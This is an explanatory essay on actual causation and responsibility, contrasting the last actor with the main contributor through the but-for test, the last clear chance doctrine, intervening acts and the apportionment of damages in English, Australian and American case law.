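# The Last Actor and the Main Contributor: Actual Causation in Moral and Legal Judgement

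## The question and the basic terms

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as one driver's mistake and one pedestrian's death. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists study it largely because people hold one another responsible for what they cause. The relation becomes hard to trace when several people contributed to the same harm. This difficulty often arises when people act one after another. Others may then blame the person who had the last chance to prevent the harm or the person who did most to bring it about, and these are often different people.

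A story from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem. A car has two drivers. John, the main driver, is travelling at the speed limit in the right-hand lane of a mountain road. He rounds a bend and sees a man walking ahead in his lane. He hits the brakes, but they fail. The left-hand lane is empty, so changing lanes would kill nobody, but John stays where he is. Hank, the secondary driver, can override John's decision but does not, and the car runs over the man and kills him.

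Awad and colleagues call this a missed intervention. They pair it with a "bad intervention", in which the main driver correctly keeps to an empty lane and the secondary driver steers the car into a pedestrian in the other lane. Only the secondary driver errs there, and it is fairly obvious whom to blame. When both drivers err, as in the missed intervention, people might shift blame towards the agent "who contributed the most to the outcome", which Awad and colleagues take to be John, or towards the agent "who had the last opportunity to act", which is Hank. Awad and Levine (2020) kept the same two answers in the journal version of the study. Both versions also include cars in which software replaces one or both drivers.

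On this reading, John is the main contributor, the agent whose conduct contributed most to the outcome, whenever that conduct occurred. Hank is the last actor, the agent who acted, or could have acted, last before the outcome. The last-opportunity principle is the idea that responsibility falls mainly on the agent who had the last opportunity to prevent the outcome.

### Actual causes and but-for causes

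Whether John or Hank caused the man's death is a question about an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) use smoking to distinguish such questions from general ones, which are about kinds of events. The claim "Joe's smoking caused his cancer" is about an actual cause, and it could be false even though smoking causes cancer in general, since Joe might have fallen ill for some other reason.

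The dominant legal test for an actual cause is the but-for test. A court asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted as he did. If not, the act was a but-for cause. PastPaperHero, a study site for law students, lists *R v White* (1910) among the English authorities on the test. In that case, according to the legal news site Legal Cheek, a man put poison in his mother's drink. She took a few sips and died in her sleep, but tests showed that poor health had killed her, not the poison. She would have died even without the poison, so her son was guilty only of attempted murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it isolates something people seem to care about a lot, namely whether the defendant's act made a difference.

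Two kinds of case are difficult for the but-for test. One is overdetermination, in which two or more events were each sufficient for the outcome, so none was a but-for cause. Suppose two people each start a fire, and the fires join and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. On a strict reading of the test, neither person caused the loss. Courts uniformly reject this conclusion and hold both people liable.

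The other is pre-emption, in which one event produces the outcome before a second event that would also have been sufficient can do so. Suppose the fires do not join, and one burns the house down shortly before the other arrives. Neither fire was necessary for the loss of the house, yet the first plainly caused it, and courts hold only the person who started that fire liable. They can partly save the but-for test here by considering timing, since the house would have stood a little longer without the first fire.

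The two drivers belong to neither kind, as a comparison of the three cases makes clear.

| Case | Without the first event | Without the second event | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires join | The house burns | The house burns | Neither |
| One fire arrives before the other | The house burns, slightly later | The house burns | Neither |
| Two drivers both fail to steer away | The man lives | The man lives | Both |

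### Chains and sequences

When people act at different times, it also matters whether the earlier act brought about the later one. In a causal chain, the first agent's act brings about the second agent's act, which brings about the outcome. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses murder for hire as its model and begins with the American case of Jennifer Faith, who instructed her boyfriend, Darrin Lopez, to kill her husband.

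In an independent sequence, the agents act one after another, but neither act brings about the other. Cheung and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Someone throws a lit cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire, and a second person then pours petrol on the flames. The cigarette started the fire, but it did not make the second person pour the petrol.

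The structure affects what would have happened if one of the agents had not acted. Lopez would probably have had no reason to kill anyone without Faith's instruction, whereas Faith might have found someone else or done it herself without Lopez. Cheung and colleagues point out that the more distant agent in a chain can therefore look like the more necessary cause, even though the nearer one physically did the harm. This does not apply to the cigarette and the petrol, because the person with the petrol was not carrying out anyone's plan.

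John and Hank form an independent sequence. John's failure to change lanes gave Hank something to correct, but it did not lead Hank to leave the override unused. A finding about people who hire killers does not automatically apply to John and Hank.

### Why the but-for test leaves the drivers tied

The man would have lived if John had changed lanes or if Hank had overridden him, so each failure was a but-for cause of the death. Lawyers class such failures as ordinary concurrent causes, each necessary for the harm but sufficient only together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual rule is that each wrongdoer is fully liable. When the wrong is a failure to act, the rule covers only people who had a legal duty to act. A hiker who could have shouted a warning but kept quiet is usually not liable. John and Hank had each taken on a job in the car, so both presumably had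 such a duty, which would make each of them fully liable.

The but-for test cannot distinguish between the two drivers, because it gives only a yes or no answer and the answer is yes for both. The order of events also makes no difference to the result. A court imagines that one driver's failure had not happened, keeps the rest of the situation the same and looks at the outcome, regardless of which driver decided first.

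The test also admits far more than two causes. The man would have lived if the brakes had worked, or if he had walked somewhere else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry VIII's obesity was probably a necessary condition of England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Some criterion other than necessity has to single out the two drivers before anyone can choose between them.

Lawyers have proposed replacements for the test, mostly to handle overdetermination. Under the NESS test, one of the best known, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. This works well for the two fires, since each belongs to its own sufficient set. In the car case, however, it doesn't distinguish John's failure from Hank's, because both are necessary elements of the same sufficient set.

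Calling one driver the main contributor requires a notion of causation that comes in degrees. Courts use such a notion when they divide damages between several wrongdoers, where strength of causal connection is one of the factors they weigh, alongside degrees of fault. Sometimes the idea has a fairly clear physical meaning. If one attacker stabs a victim mortally, another inflicts a lesser wound, and the victim dies of blood loss, the amount of blood lost from each wound roughly measures each attacker's contribution. It is much less clear how to measure the contributions of two people who each failed to turn a car. The case for naming John is that he was driving and the car was on the course he had chosen. A sceptic could reply that two equally necessary failures contribute equally, and that the main driver just has the more prominent job.

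### Cause, blame, punishment and payment

"Who was responsible for the man's death?" can mean at least four things: who caused it, who is to blame for it, who should be punished and who must pay. People often treat these as one question, but a principle that suits one may not suit the others.

People can cause harm without being to blame for it, and they can be at fault without causing the harm that follows. Lagnado and colleagues describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot dead a barrister who was pointing a gun at the police. He had wounds to the brain, the heart and the liver, each of which could have killed him by itself, so his death is also a real case of overdetermination. The marksmen caused his death but were not to blame in law, because the inquest jury found that they had used reasonable force in defence of themselves or others. The jury also criticised the way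 the police had handled the siege, including their failure to consider letting the barrister's wife or a close friend speak to him, but decided that none of these shortcomings had contributed to his death.

Blame depends partly on what a person was supposed to do beforehand. Lagnado and colleagues call a person's duties towards future events prospective responsibility, and distinguish it from retrospective responsibility for what has already happened. John had a duty to drive safely, and Hank had a duty to watch John and correct him. Someone who thinks a supervisor's lapse is worse or more forgivable than a driver's will blame the two men unequally, while agreeing that both were causes.

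Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, as dealing with private wrongs to individuals, and criminal law as dealing with public wrongs to all members of society. On one common view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tort law is meant to make people compensate those they have wrongfully injured, and criminal law is meant to give wrongdoers the punishment they deserve. Many legal economists see both as ways of discouraging harmful behaviour. Damages for a death are a sum of money, so a larger share for John can mean a smaller one for Hank. Punishment need not be divided this way, since a court can sentence two people to the maximum for the same killing.

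The English case *Nettleship v Weston* shows how judgements of causation, moral blame, criminal guilt and civil liability can differ. Mr Nettleship was teaching Mrs Weston, a friend's wife, to drive. She lost control on a bend and hit a lamp post, and he fractured his knee. A criminal court convicted her of careless driving. When he sued her for damages, the Court of Appeal ruled in 1971 that she had to meet the standard of an experienced driver and was liable to him. Lord Denning, one of the three judges, nevertheless thought she was not morally at fault. He placed the loss on her largely because she was insured. The court also halved Nettleship's damages because he had been partly in control of the car.

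### Acting last and having the last real opportunity

Nettleship was also the last person to act before the crash. He told Weston to straighten the wheel, but she panicked and failed to do so. According to e-lawresources' summary of the facts, he then grabbed the handbrake and tried to straighten the wheel himself, but it was too late to keep the car off the pavement. Hank, by contrast, could have saved the man's life but did nothing.

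Both men are last actors, but the last-opportunity principle applies only to Hank. A real opportunity requires an option that would have prevented the outcome, and enough time and control to take it. One could reasonably also require knowledge, since a secondary driver who had not seen the pedestrian would have had an opportunity only in a weak sense. Nettleship may have had a real opportunity a few seconds earlier, when he chose to speak rather than reach for the wheel. But blaming him on that basis would mean blaming him for the earlier choice, not for his late grab at the handbrake.

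Awad and colleagues removed this uncertainty by telling their readers that an override would have saved the man. Courts seldom know this in real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To decide whether the destruction made a difference, a court has to guess whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver and thrown it in time and far enough. The same guesswork arises whenever a court asks whether the last person on the scene could have prevented the harm.

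Voting separates order from opportunity more cleanly. Suppose three people vote in turn on a motion that needs two votes to pass. If the first two vote in favour, the motion has passed before the third person votes. If the first two split, the third person decides the outcome. The third voter is then pivotal, meaning that he or she could have changed the outcome by acting differently while everyone else's conduct stayed fixed. The third voter comes last in both cases. An observer who blames the third voter only after a split could be following the last-opportunity principle. If the observer blames the third voter just as much when the motion had already passed, he or she must be responding to something else, perhaps to the voter's coming last or to what the vote revealed about the voter.

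## The last clear chance rule in negligence law

For about a century, courts in many common-law countries decided some accident cases by asking who had the last real opportunity to prevent the harm. American lawyers call the rule last clear chance, and British and Australian lawyers call it last opportunity. It applied when both the claimant and the defendant had been careless. If the defendant could still have avoided the accident when the claimant no longer could, the claimant recovered full damages.

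The rule settled disputes between an injured person and a wrongdoer, not between two wrongdoers who had injured someone else. Suppose the man on the mountain road had been careless to walk in a traffic lane. Last clear chance might have helped his family sue John or Hank, but the court could not have used it to decide which driver was more responsible. The rule's history is still relevant to the last-opportunity principle, because judges spent decades trying to state the idea precisely enough for juries to use.

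### The pole and the donkey

The last clear chance rule grew out of the harsh common-law defence of contributory negligence. Under that defence, a claimant who failed to take reasonable care of his own person or property lost his claim completely, even if the defendant had been careless too. Lawyers usually trace the defence to *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a decision of the Court of King's Bench. Forrester had put a pole across part of a road in Derby while repairing his house. Butterfield was riding as fast as his horse could go one evening when he hit the pole, although there was enough light to see it from a hundred yards away. The jury found for Forrester, and the judges refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, held that a claimant had to show both that the defendant was at fault and that he himself had taken ordinary care.

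*Davies v Mann* (1842) produced the exception. Whitney's *Davies v Mann*, a case brief for an economics course, reproduces the report. Davies had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. Mann's servant drove a wagon and three horses down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace" and ran over the donkey, which died soon afterwards. Mann's lawyer relied on *Butterfield*, but Davies kept the forty shillings the jury had awarded him, because the servant could have avoided the animal by taking proper care. One judge reasoned that otherwise a man might justify driving over goods left on the road, or even over someone asleep there.

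Both results fit the last-opportunity principle. Butterfield was the last person who could have prevented his own fall, and Mann's servant was the last who could have saved the donkey. But the judges in *Davies* did not put it that way. The trial judge had asked the jury about the "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause closely enough connected with the harm to carry liability. The judges also faulted the servant for his speed, not for failing to react. He was walking or riding some way behind his horses, so he may have had little chance of stopping them by the time the donkey was in front of him.

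### The search for a formula

Later judges accepted the exception but had trouble stating it. The High Court of Australia traced their attempts in *Alford v Magee* (1952). In *Radley v London and North Western Railway* (1876), an engine driver met an obstruction and unreasonably ignored a warning of danger. Lord Penzance stated the exception in general terms, saying that a claimant's negligence did not excuse a defendant who could, by ordinary care, have avoided the harm in the end. But nearly every negligent defendant could have done so. The textbook writer John Salmond objected that, read literally, the statement abolished the defence of contributory negligence.

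A condition about time was meant to solve this. The High Court credited Salmond's 1907 textbook with the expression "last opportunity", although the English reviewer William Wills had used much the same test in 1886. Under Salmond's version, a claimant's negligence was no defence if the defendant had a later opportunity than the claimant to avoid the accident by reasonable care, and knew or ought to have known of the danger. Judges in Victoria, Australia, gave juries this test for many years.

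The Privy Council soon upset it in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v Loach* (1915), which the law reports published in 1916. A railway car killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing, and a jury found that he had not watched properly for traffic. According to Casemine's commentary on the case, *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, the car had a defective brake and was going too fast. The Privy Council held the railway solely liable.

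The bad brake made it hard to say that the railway had a real last opportunity. Lawyers who wanted to keep Salmond's rule had to treat the railway as having a "constructive" last opportunity, the one it would have had with a sound brake. But the brake was already defective when Sands reached the crossing, so a rule about the last opportunity now based liability on an earlier fault.

In *The Volute* (1922), a shipping case, Lord Birkenhead used a narrower phrase, "subsequent and severable" negligence. The High Court of Australia found it hard to say what "severable" added. It thought the phrase suited only cases in which the defendant actually knew of the claimant's negligence and could actually have avoided the harm.

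Admiralty courts had a better solution, which was to divide the loss when both ships were at fault. An Act of 1911 refined this method, and by 1919 Salmond himself had concluded that it was the only satisfactory rule. The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 extended it to ordinary claims in England. Courts could now apportion the loss by reducing a careless claimant's damages, so they no longer needed an exception to a complete bar on such claims. Four years later Lord Justice Denning called the last opportunity rule "dead".

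### The American version

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, which summarises American tort law for judges, instead divides last clear chance into two sections. Section 479 covers a helpless claimant, who can no longer avoid the harm by taking care, such as someone whose foot is stuck in a railway track. Section 480 covers an inattentive claimant, who could still escape if he noticed the danger, such as someone walking along the track with his back to the train.

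| Claimant | Defendant knew of the claimant's situation | Defendant did not know, but should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Helpless (section 479) | Recovers, if the defendant realised the danger or had reason to | Recovers, if the defendant would have discovered the danger by keeping the lookout he owed the claimant |
| Inattentive (section 480) | Recovers, if the defendant realised that the claimant was not paying attention or had reason to | Does not recover |

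To recover, a claimant must also show that the defendant negligently failed to use an opportunity to avoid the harm that existed at that moment. As worded, this requirement seems to exclude the railway in *Loach*, since a driver with a useless brake has no such opportunity.

The order of events cannot explain the second row. The person strolling along the track can step aside until the train is almost upon him, long after the driver has lost the chance to stop. He may be the last person able to prevent the accident, but he still recovers damages if the driver saw that he was not paying attention and carried on. The driver's knowledge counts against him. If neither of them was looking, the claimant recovers nothing.

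### Where the rule survives

Most American states have replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, under which a claimant's carelessness reduces his damages. Abraham and White (2025) report in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* that most courts that have considered the question since this change have held that last clear chance no longer applies. The rule survives mainly where contributory negligence is still a complete bar to recovery: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, with exceptions for some road accidents, the District of Columbia.

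North Carolina's courts still regularly use the last clear chance rule. Crenshaw, in *Fault Lines*, describes *Outlaw v Johnson* (2008), in which a tractor-trailer hit a steamroller travelling at five or six miles an hour on a highway. The steamroller's driver had failed to notice the traffic behind him, but he kept his verdict because the truck driver had had the time and ability to avoid him. In *Pearce v Rosenblum*, the jury found both a pedestrian and the motorist who hit him negligent, and the pedestrian argued that the motorist had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2005), the Court of Appeals refused to apply the rule because the pedestrian had been in control of the danger and had chosen to take a risk. The state's model jury instructions, the UNC School of Government's *Last Clear Chance*, cite authority that a pedestrian's peril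 must be "helpless or inadvertent" for the rule to apply.

According to the law-firm guide *Last Clear Chance Doctrine in North Carolina*, the Court of Appeals repeated in *Creech v Town of Cornelius* (2024) that a judge may put last clear chance to a jury when the evidence reasonably supports each element of the rule. The complete bar to recovery, to which the rule is an exception, is also still in force. In *Moseley v Hendricks* (2025), a man whose eye was injured by a golf ball at a driving range lost his negligence claims in the Supreme Court of North Carolina because he had not taken reasonable care for his own safety.

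Some states with comparative negligence still bar a claimant who was more at fault than the defendant. Last clear chance could have softened that bar too, but courts have abandoned the rule in these states as well. Abraham and White suggest that the courts may have wanted to avoid the paradox of a more careless claimant recovering more than a careful one. If the loss is $100,000, a claimant who was 40 per cent at fault recovers $60,000. One who was 60 per cent at fault normally recovers nothing, but with last clear chance he would recover the full $100,000.

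The last-opportunity principle has lasted better in the law of damages. Under the doctrine of avoidable consequences, most states refuse an injured person damages for any extra harm he suffers by unreasonably ignoring a doctor's advice. Abraham and White call this doctrine the mirror image of last clear chance, because here the claimant had the last opportunity to prevent the harm and didn't take it. They think courts should, for consistency, keep both doctrines or drop both, yet courts have dropped only last clear chance, apparently without noticing the connection.

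The lawyers who drafted the American Law Institute's new Restatement on remedies defended the avoidable consequences rule by arguing that after the injury the parties are no longer interacting and only the claimant can affect how much worse things get. Abraham and White reply that almost the same reasoning would support other rules that courts have rejected. In 2022 the Institute's members voted 36 to 33 against a proposal to replace the complete bar with comparative negligence.

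### Was the last fault the real cause?

The oldest argument for the last clear chance rule is that the later fault was the real cause of the accident. Wills wrote in 1889 that the law holds liable the person "who was in the main the cause of the injury", and he took this main contributor to be the last actor, the person with the last clear opportunity to avoid the injury. In *Allen v Redding* (1934), a High Court of Australia case, the trial judge reasoned in the same way about a driver who had hit a pedestrian. He held that even if the pedestrian had been careless, the driver had the last opportunity to avoid the accident and was its "sole cause".

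The but-for test does not support this, since it treats Davies and Mann's servant alike, just as it does John and Hank. Salmond gave another reason for doubt. When two careless drivers collide and a passenger in the first car is hurt, the first driver's negligence defeats his own claim against the second driver but not the passenger's. Salmond argued that whether this negligence caused the collision cannot depend on who sues.

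Francis Bohlen, an American torts scholar, accepted in 1908 that the rule was not really about causation. He called it "an arbitrary legal conception of proximity" and thought it suited cases where the defendant knew, or would have known if alert, that the claimant was in danger and could not help himself. A decade later, another commentator defended the rule on grounds of social policy and justice. I find this the more convincing defence, but it means that acting last is only a rough sign of knowledge or control.

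The High Court of Australia took a similar view. It thought the cases rested on the idea that the two parties' positions sometimes differ so much that it would be unfair to regard the claimant as the author of his own harm.

### The incentive to take care

Economists defend the rule on other grounds, asking which rule would lead people to prevent accidents with the least effort and expense. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, gives the example of a driver who opens his car door without checking the mirror. Checking is much easier than making all other traffic keep its distance from parked cars. But once the door is open, an approaching driver may be able to avoid a collision more easily than anyone else, by braking or swerving. If the first driver's mistake bars him from claiming damages, the approaching driver has less reason to brake or swerve.

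The economist Donald Wittman analysed this problem in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* (1981). One of his illustrations is *McKee v Malenfant*, in which one person negligently left a truck standing on a highway and another drove into it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance to avoid the collision. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving the parked truck off the road would cost its owner 2, steering safely round it would cost the second driver 5, and a collision would do 100 of damage, all to the parked truck.

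| Rule | What the second driver does if the truck is in the road | What leaving it there costs the owner | What a calculating owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | Saves the 5 and hits the truck | 100 | Moves it for 2 |
| Last clear chance | Spends 5 to avoid paying 100 | 0 | Leaves it there |
| Wittman's proposal | Spends 5 to avoid paying 100 | 5 | Moves it for 2 |

If the owner left the truck there by mistake, last clear chance is better than the complete bar, because the second driver spends 5 to prevent a loss of 100. But an owner who expects other drivers to steer round his truck has no reason to move it, so the total cost of precautions rises from 2 to 5. According to Visscher, the law and economics scholars William Landes and Richard Posner also noted that the rule might weaken the first party's incentive to take care.

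Wittman proposed charging the first party for the extra care that his mistake forces on the second, a rule he called marginal cost liability. The first party also bears any loss that occurs despite that care, but if the second party does not take the extra care, he is liable for the loss. This gives both parties a reason to act sensibly. Visscher doubts that the rule is practical, and drivers seem unlikely to sue for the cost of a swerve. Wittman thought that criminal penalties could partly serve the same purpose, since a fine for leaving a truck on the highway makes the owner pay for the trouble he causes.

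For incentives to weaken, the second party's care must also be almost completely effective. In another of Visscher's examples, an accident costs the victim 100 and his own precautions cost 2. Even if the injurer is careful, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent when the victim is careless and 6 per cent when the victim is careful. If the victim must bear the cost of accidents that a careful injurer fails to prevent, his expected cost is 10 if he is careless and 8, including precautions, if he is careful, so he still has a reason to take care. People whose own lives are at risk have an even stronger reason.

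### The objections

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it is all or nothing. *The Last Opportunity*, a 1928 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes two New Zealand motorists who sued each other after a collision. The judge told the jury that if both men had been negligent, they would have to consider who had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. The jury found for one of the men and awarded him £133. Even if the jury had thought the two almost equally careless, the rule would still have put the whole loss on one of them.

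Defenders of last clear chance can reply that the complete bar for contributory negligence was also all or nothing, and that their rule at least moved the loss to someone who could have prevented the accident when the claimant could not. This was a good reply when courts had to put the whole loss on one party, but it is much weaker where they can divide it.

Another objection is that the rule can reward a claimant for negligence that left him unable to avoid the accident. In *Alford v Magee*, Leslie Alford died in a collision between his motorcycle and Kevin Magee's car in a Melbourne suburb. As the trial judge understood the argument for Alford's widow, Alford might have entered the junction too fast to avoid the car, which left Magee with the last opportunity to prevent the collision. On this argument, the claim would have been weaker if Alford had been riding slowly enough to stop. The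 High Court of Australia called the argument "entirely untenable" because it used Alford's own negligence to excuse him and to blame Magee.

The trial judge had tried to solve the problem by treating some negligence as continuing. He told the jury that if a man sets out with defective brakes, his negligence lasts until the collision, and he cannot complain that only the other driver had a chance to stop. This applies the reasoning of *Loach* to the claimant. It prevents the unfair result, but it can also leave the court without an answer. If two drivers were both speeding, each would have had a later opportunity to avoid the collision if he had driven properly, so the rule no longer favours either of them.

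The rule was also hard to apply to fast vehicles. Everything important in Alford's accident happened within two or three seconds, and the High Court thought it would seldom be realistic to say that one of two fast drivers had a chance to avoid the collision that the other lacked. The idea worked better when a car hit a pedestrian or a slow cart, but even then the court refused to make it a general test. It pointed to *Commissioner for Railways v Leahy* (1904), in which a woman crossed a railway line behind one train and walked in front of another, whose driver had failed to whistle. She could still have stopped when it was too late for him to do so, but the jury was entitled to find for her because a whistle might have made her stop in time.

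## Intervening acts and the division of fault in court

The doctrine of last clear chance helped careless claimants sue careless defendants. An earlier wrongdoer who wants to shift responsibility to a later one must instead argue that the later conduct was an intervening act. If the court agrees, the earlier wrongdoer is not liable for the harm, even though his conduct was a but-for cause of it. Lawyers say that the intervening act has broken the chain of causation. If the court disagrees, both wrongdoers remain responsible, and a civil court may divide the damages between them.

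Acting last is not enough to break the chain of causation. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, discusses two English stabbing cases in which medical staff acted last. In *Smith* (1959), a man pierced another's lung with a bayonet. People carrying the victim to a medical station dropped him twice, and a medical officer there missed the seriousness of the wound and gave him treatment that very likely increased his risk of dying. The appeal court still upheld the murder conviction, because the wound was an "operating" cause of the death. In *Jordan* (1956), the victim's wound had largely healed when hospital staff gave him too much intravenous fluid and a drug he was known not to tolerate. The wound played no part in the medical explanation of his death, so on Simester's analysis Jordan, who had stabbed him, had not killed him.

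### Free and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré offered the best-known theory of intervening acts. They held that a free and deliberate human act breaks the chain between an earlier act and the harm. On this view, people treat a voluntary act as a new starting point, not as an effect of what came before. In their example from earlier, whoever pours petrol on the burning shrub causes the fire that follows, and the person who threw the cigarette does not. If the wind had fanned the flames instead, the cigarette would still count as the cause.

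Careless acts do not count as voluntary in Hart and Honoré's sense, because the person did not intend the harm. This fits *Thompson v Fox*, in which a driver negligently ran a man over and a doctor allegedly treated the broken hip carelessly. The court held that the doctor's negligence did not relieve the driver of liability. Hart and Honoré thought that wildly abnormal conduct also breaks the causal chain. They used this to explain *Purchase v Seelye*, in which a surgeon confused a railway worker with another patient and operated on the wrong side of his groin. The railway had allegedly caused the original hernia, but it was not liable for the surgeon's mistake.

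The theory is hard to defend here. The doctor in *Thompson* was not sleepwalking or under threat, so it is odd to deny that he acted voluntarily. The legal philosopher Michael Moore objected that if free acts break the causal chain because nothing earlier causes them, careless free acts should break it too. It is also hard to see a surgeon's mistake, even a gross one, as contrary to human nature.

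Under Hart and Honoré's theory, John gains little by blaming Hank. If Hank carelessly failed to use the override, he did not act voluntarily in their sense. Even if he deliberately let the pedestrian die, he did so by omission. Simester argues that an omission alone can never be an intervening act, because its only causal role is as a failure to interrupt something already under way. A court that followed this reasoning would not release John from liability just because Hank had the last chance to save the pedestrian.

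### Foreseeability and its rivals

Judges usually ask whether the intervening act was foreseeable. In *People v. Cervantes* (2001), the California Supreme Court distinguished dependent intervening causes, which are a normal and reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's act, from independent ones, which are unforeseeable and extraordinary. Only an independent cause relieves the defendant of criminal liability. A merely possible consequence counts as foreseeable if the defendant might reasonably have contemplated it.

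Israel Cervantes, a member of the Highland Street gang, went to a birthday party given by another gang, the Alley Boys. During an argument he shot Richard Linares, an Alley Boy, through the arm and chest. Within a minute or two, other Alley Boys saw Hector Cabrera, a fellow Highland Street member, getting into his car, and killed him in a volley of shots. The prosecution's gang expert testified that such revenge was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first shooting. A jury convicted Cervantes of murdering Cabrera, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.

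The California Supreme Court reversed it. Cabrera had played no part in the quarrel, and his killers had acted with malice of their own. "Nobody forced the Alley Boys' murderous response", the court reasoned. It quoted Hart and Honoré on the free, deliberate act of a second person who exploits a situation without acting in concert with the first. Their theory explains the decision more easily than foreseeability does, because an expert had called the killing foreseeable and it could not have greatly surprised anyone at a party full of armed gang members.

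The same court had reached a different conclusion when the later actor had no real choice. In *People v. Roberts* (1992), prisoners stabbed another inmate, who grabbed a knife while in shock from blood loss and reflexively killed a guard. The court thought a jury could find that the original attacker had caused the guard's death, but it reversed the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty.

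Cheung and colleagues point out that a later act may also break the chain of causation because it is voluntary, independent, criminal, remote or indirect. These features often occur together, but when they conflict, courts apply the competing tests inconsistently. Judges also disagree about how precisely the defendant must have foreseen what happened. Someone who shoots a gang member at a party can easily foresee further violence, but not that several people will shoot a particular man as he drives away. A judge can therefore influence the result by choosing a broad or narrow description of the harm.

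Courts make an exception for people whose job was to guard against the later wrong. In *Hines v. Garrett*, a train conductor forgot to stop at a station and let an eighteen-year-old woman off about half a mile beyond it at night. Two men raped her as she walked back. Their crimes were free and deliberate, but the Virginia court held the railway liable because exposing her to that danger was what made it negligent. If a later crime always broke the chain of causation, a duty to protect people from crime would have little effect.

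### Why the hired killer does not displace the hirer

A person who hires a killer remains responsible for the death, even though the killer acts freely, deliberately and last. Hart and Honoré's principle does not relieve the hirer, because it covers only people who are not acting in concert. The killer is carrying out the hirer's plan, and the death is the result the hirer wanted. A court that asks whether the death was foreseeable will reach the same answer.

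The rules on complicity also prevent the hirer from escaping liability because someone else did the killing. In *People v. Carney* (2023), the California Supreme Court explained that a murder conviction requires an act of either the defendant or an accomplice to be the proximate cause of death. The seriousness of each person's crime depends on that person's own state of mind. Someone who brings about a death through another person, with malice and premeditation, can be guilty of first-degree murder. According to Cheung and colleagues, American and British criminal law generally treats the hirer as at least as culpable as the killer, and often as more culpable, although the lay people in their experiments blamed the killer more.

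Criminal courts do not need to identify the main contributor either. In *Carney*, Lonnie and Louis Mitchell fought a gun battle with rivals outside a barbershop in Sacramento. One of the rivals, James Carney, fired the shot that killed a woman who was shielding her two-year-old son. The jury convicted Carney of voluntary manslaughter and the Mitchells of the more serious crime of first-degree murder. The California Supreme Court upheld the Mitchells' convictions because their part in the gunfight had contributed substantially to her death. It noted that a jury need not decide which of several concurrent causes was the principal one.

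The hirer's position is less clear when the attacker goes beyond his instructions. Suppose the hirer orders a beating and the attacker decides on his own to kill. The violence is foreseeable, but the decision to kill may look like a free act outside the common plan. Cheung and colleagues think differing responses to such cases reflect conflicting moral intuitions as well as differences in the facts.

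### Dividing the damages

Civil courts often have to rank the people involved. The Australian case *Chapman v Hearse* (1961) closely parallels the story of John and Hank, because two people were careless one after the other and a third person died. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' summary, Chapman's careless driving caused a collision that left him unconscious in the road. Dr Cherry came to help him. Hearse, also driving carelessly, failed to see the doctor and killed him. When the doctor's executor sued Hearse, the trial judge ordered Hearse to pay damages and Chapman to contribute a quarter of the sum.

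Chapman appealed twice and lost both times. He argued that nobody could have foreseen that a doctor would be among the first to arrive and that another driver would then run him down. The High Court of Australia held it was enough that a consequence of the same general character was reasonably foreseeable after a collision on a busy highway on a dark, wet night. The court also rejected his argument, by analogy with the last opportunity rule, that Hearse's later negligence should relieve him of liability.

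Hearse, the last actor, bore three times as much of the loss as Chapman, but not necessarily because he acted last. Hearse's car killed the doctor, whereas Chapman had only created the situation that brought the doctor into the road. A judge who ignored the order of events could have reached the same figure by comparing the drivers' physical roles.

When English and Scottish courts reduce a careless claimant's damages, they weigh both blameworthiness and "causative potency", meaning how much each person's fault contributed to the damage. The 1945 Act requires only a "just and equitable" result. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how much judges can disagree when applying this standard.

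The claimant in *Jackson* was a 13-year-old girl who got off a school minibus on a country road in north-east Scotland on a January afternoon in 2004, about 40 minutes after sunset. She stepped out from behind the bus and began to run across the road. A car travelling at about 50 mph hit her and injured her severely. The driver had been able to see the stationary bus for at least 200 metres but had not slowed down. He should have been doing no more than 40 mph, and with another 1.12 seconds she would have got clear. But by the time she appeared, the car was only 30 to 40 metres away and he could not have avoided her.

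| Court | The girl's share of responsibility | What she would receive for each £100,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 90% | £10,000 |
| Scottish appeal court | 70% | £30,000 |
| UK Supreme Court, by three votes to two | 50% | £50,000 |

All three courts relied on the same findings of fact. The trial judge's reasoning was close to the last-opportunity principle. He called the girl's movement into the road the "overwhelmingly greater cause" of the accident, because she made it when the driver could no longer avoid a collision. The appeal court thought he had given too little weight to her age and the driver's speed. Lord Reed, for the majority in the UK Supreme Court, held that the injury depended on both her crossing and the driver's conduct. He considered the driver's conduct at least as important a cause as hers, and at least as blameworthy. The two dissenting judges would have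 kept her share of responsibility at 70 per cent.

Lord Reed accepted that no division could be "demonstrably correct". Judges cannot measure causal strength or blame precisely, and in a case like this they are also comparing different kinds of fault. The driver broke a duty to someone else, while the girl failed to look after herself. This difference is less of a problem between two defendants such as John and Hank, who both owed the victim a duty.

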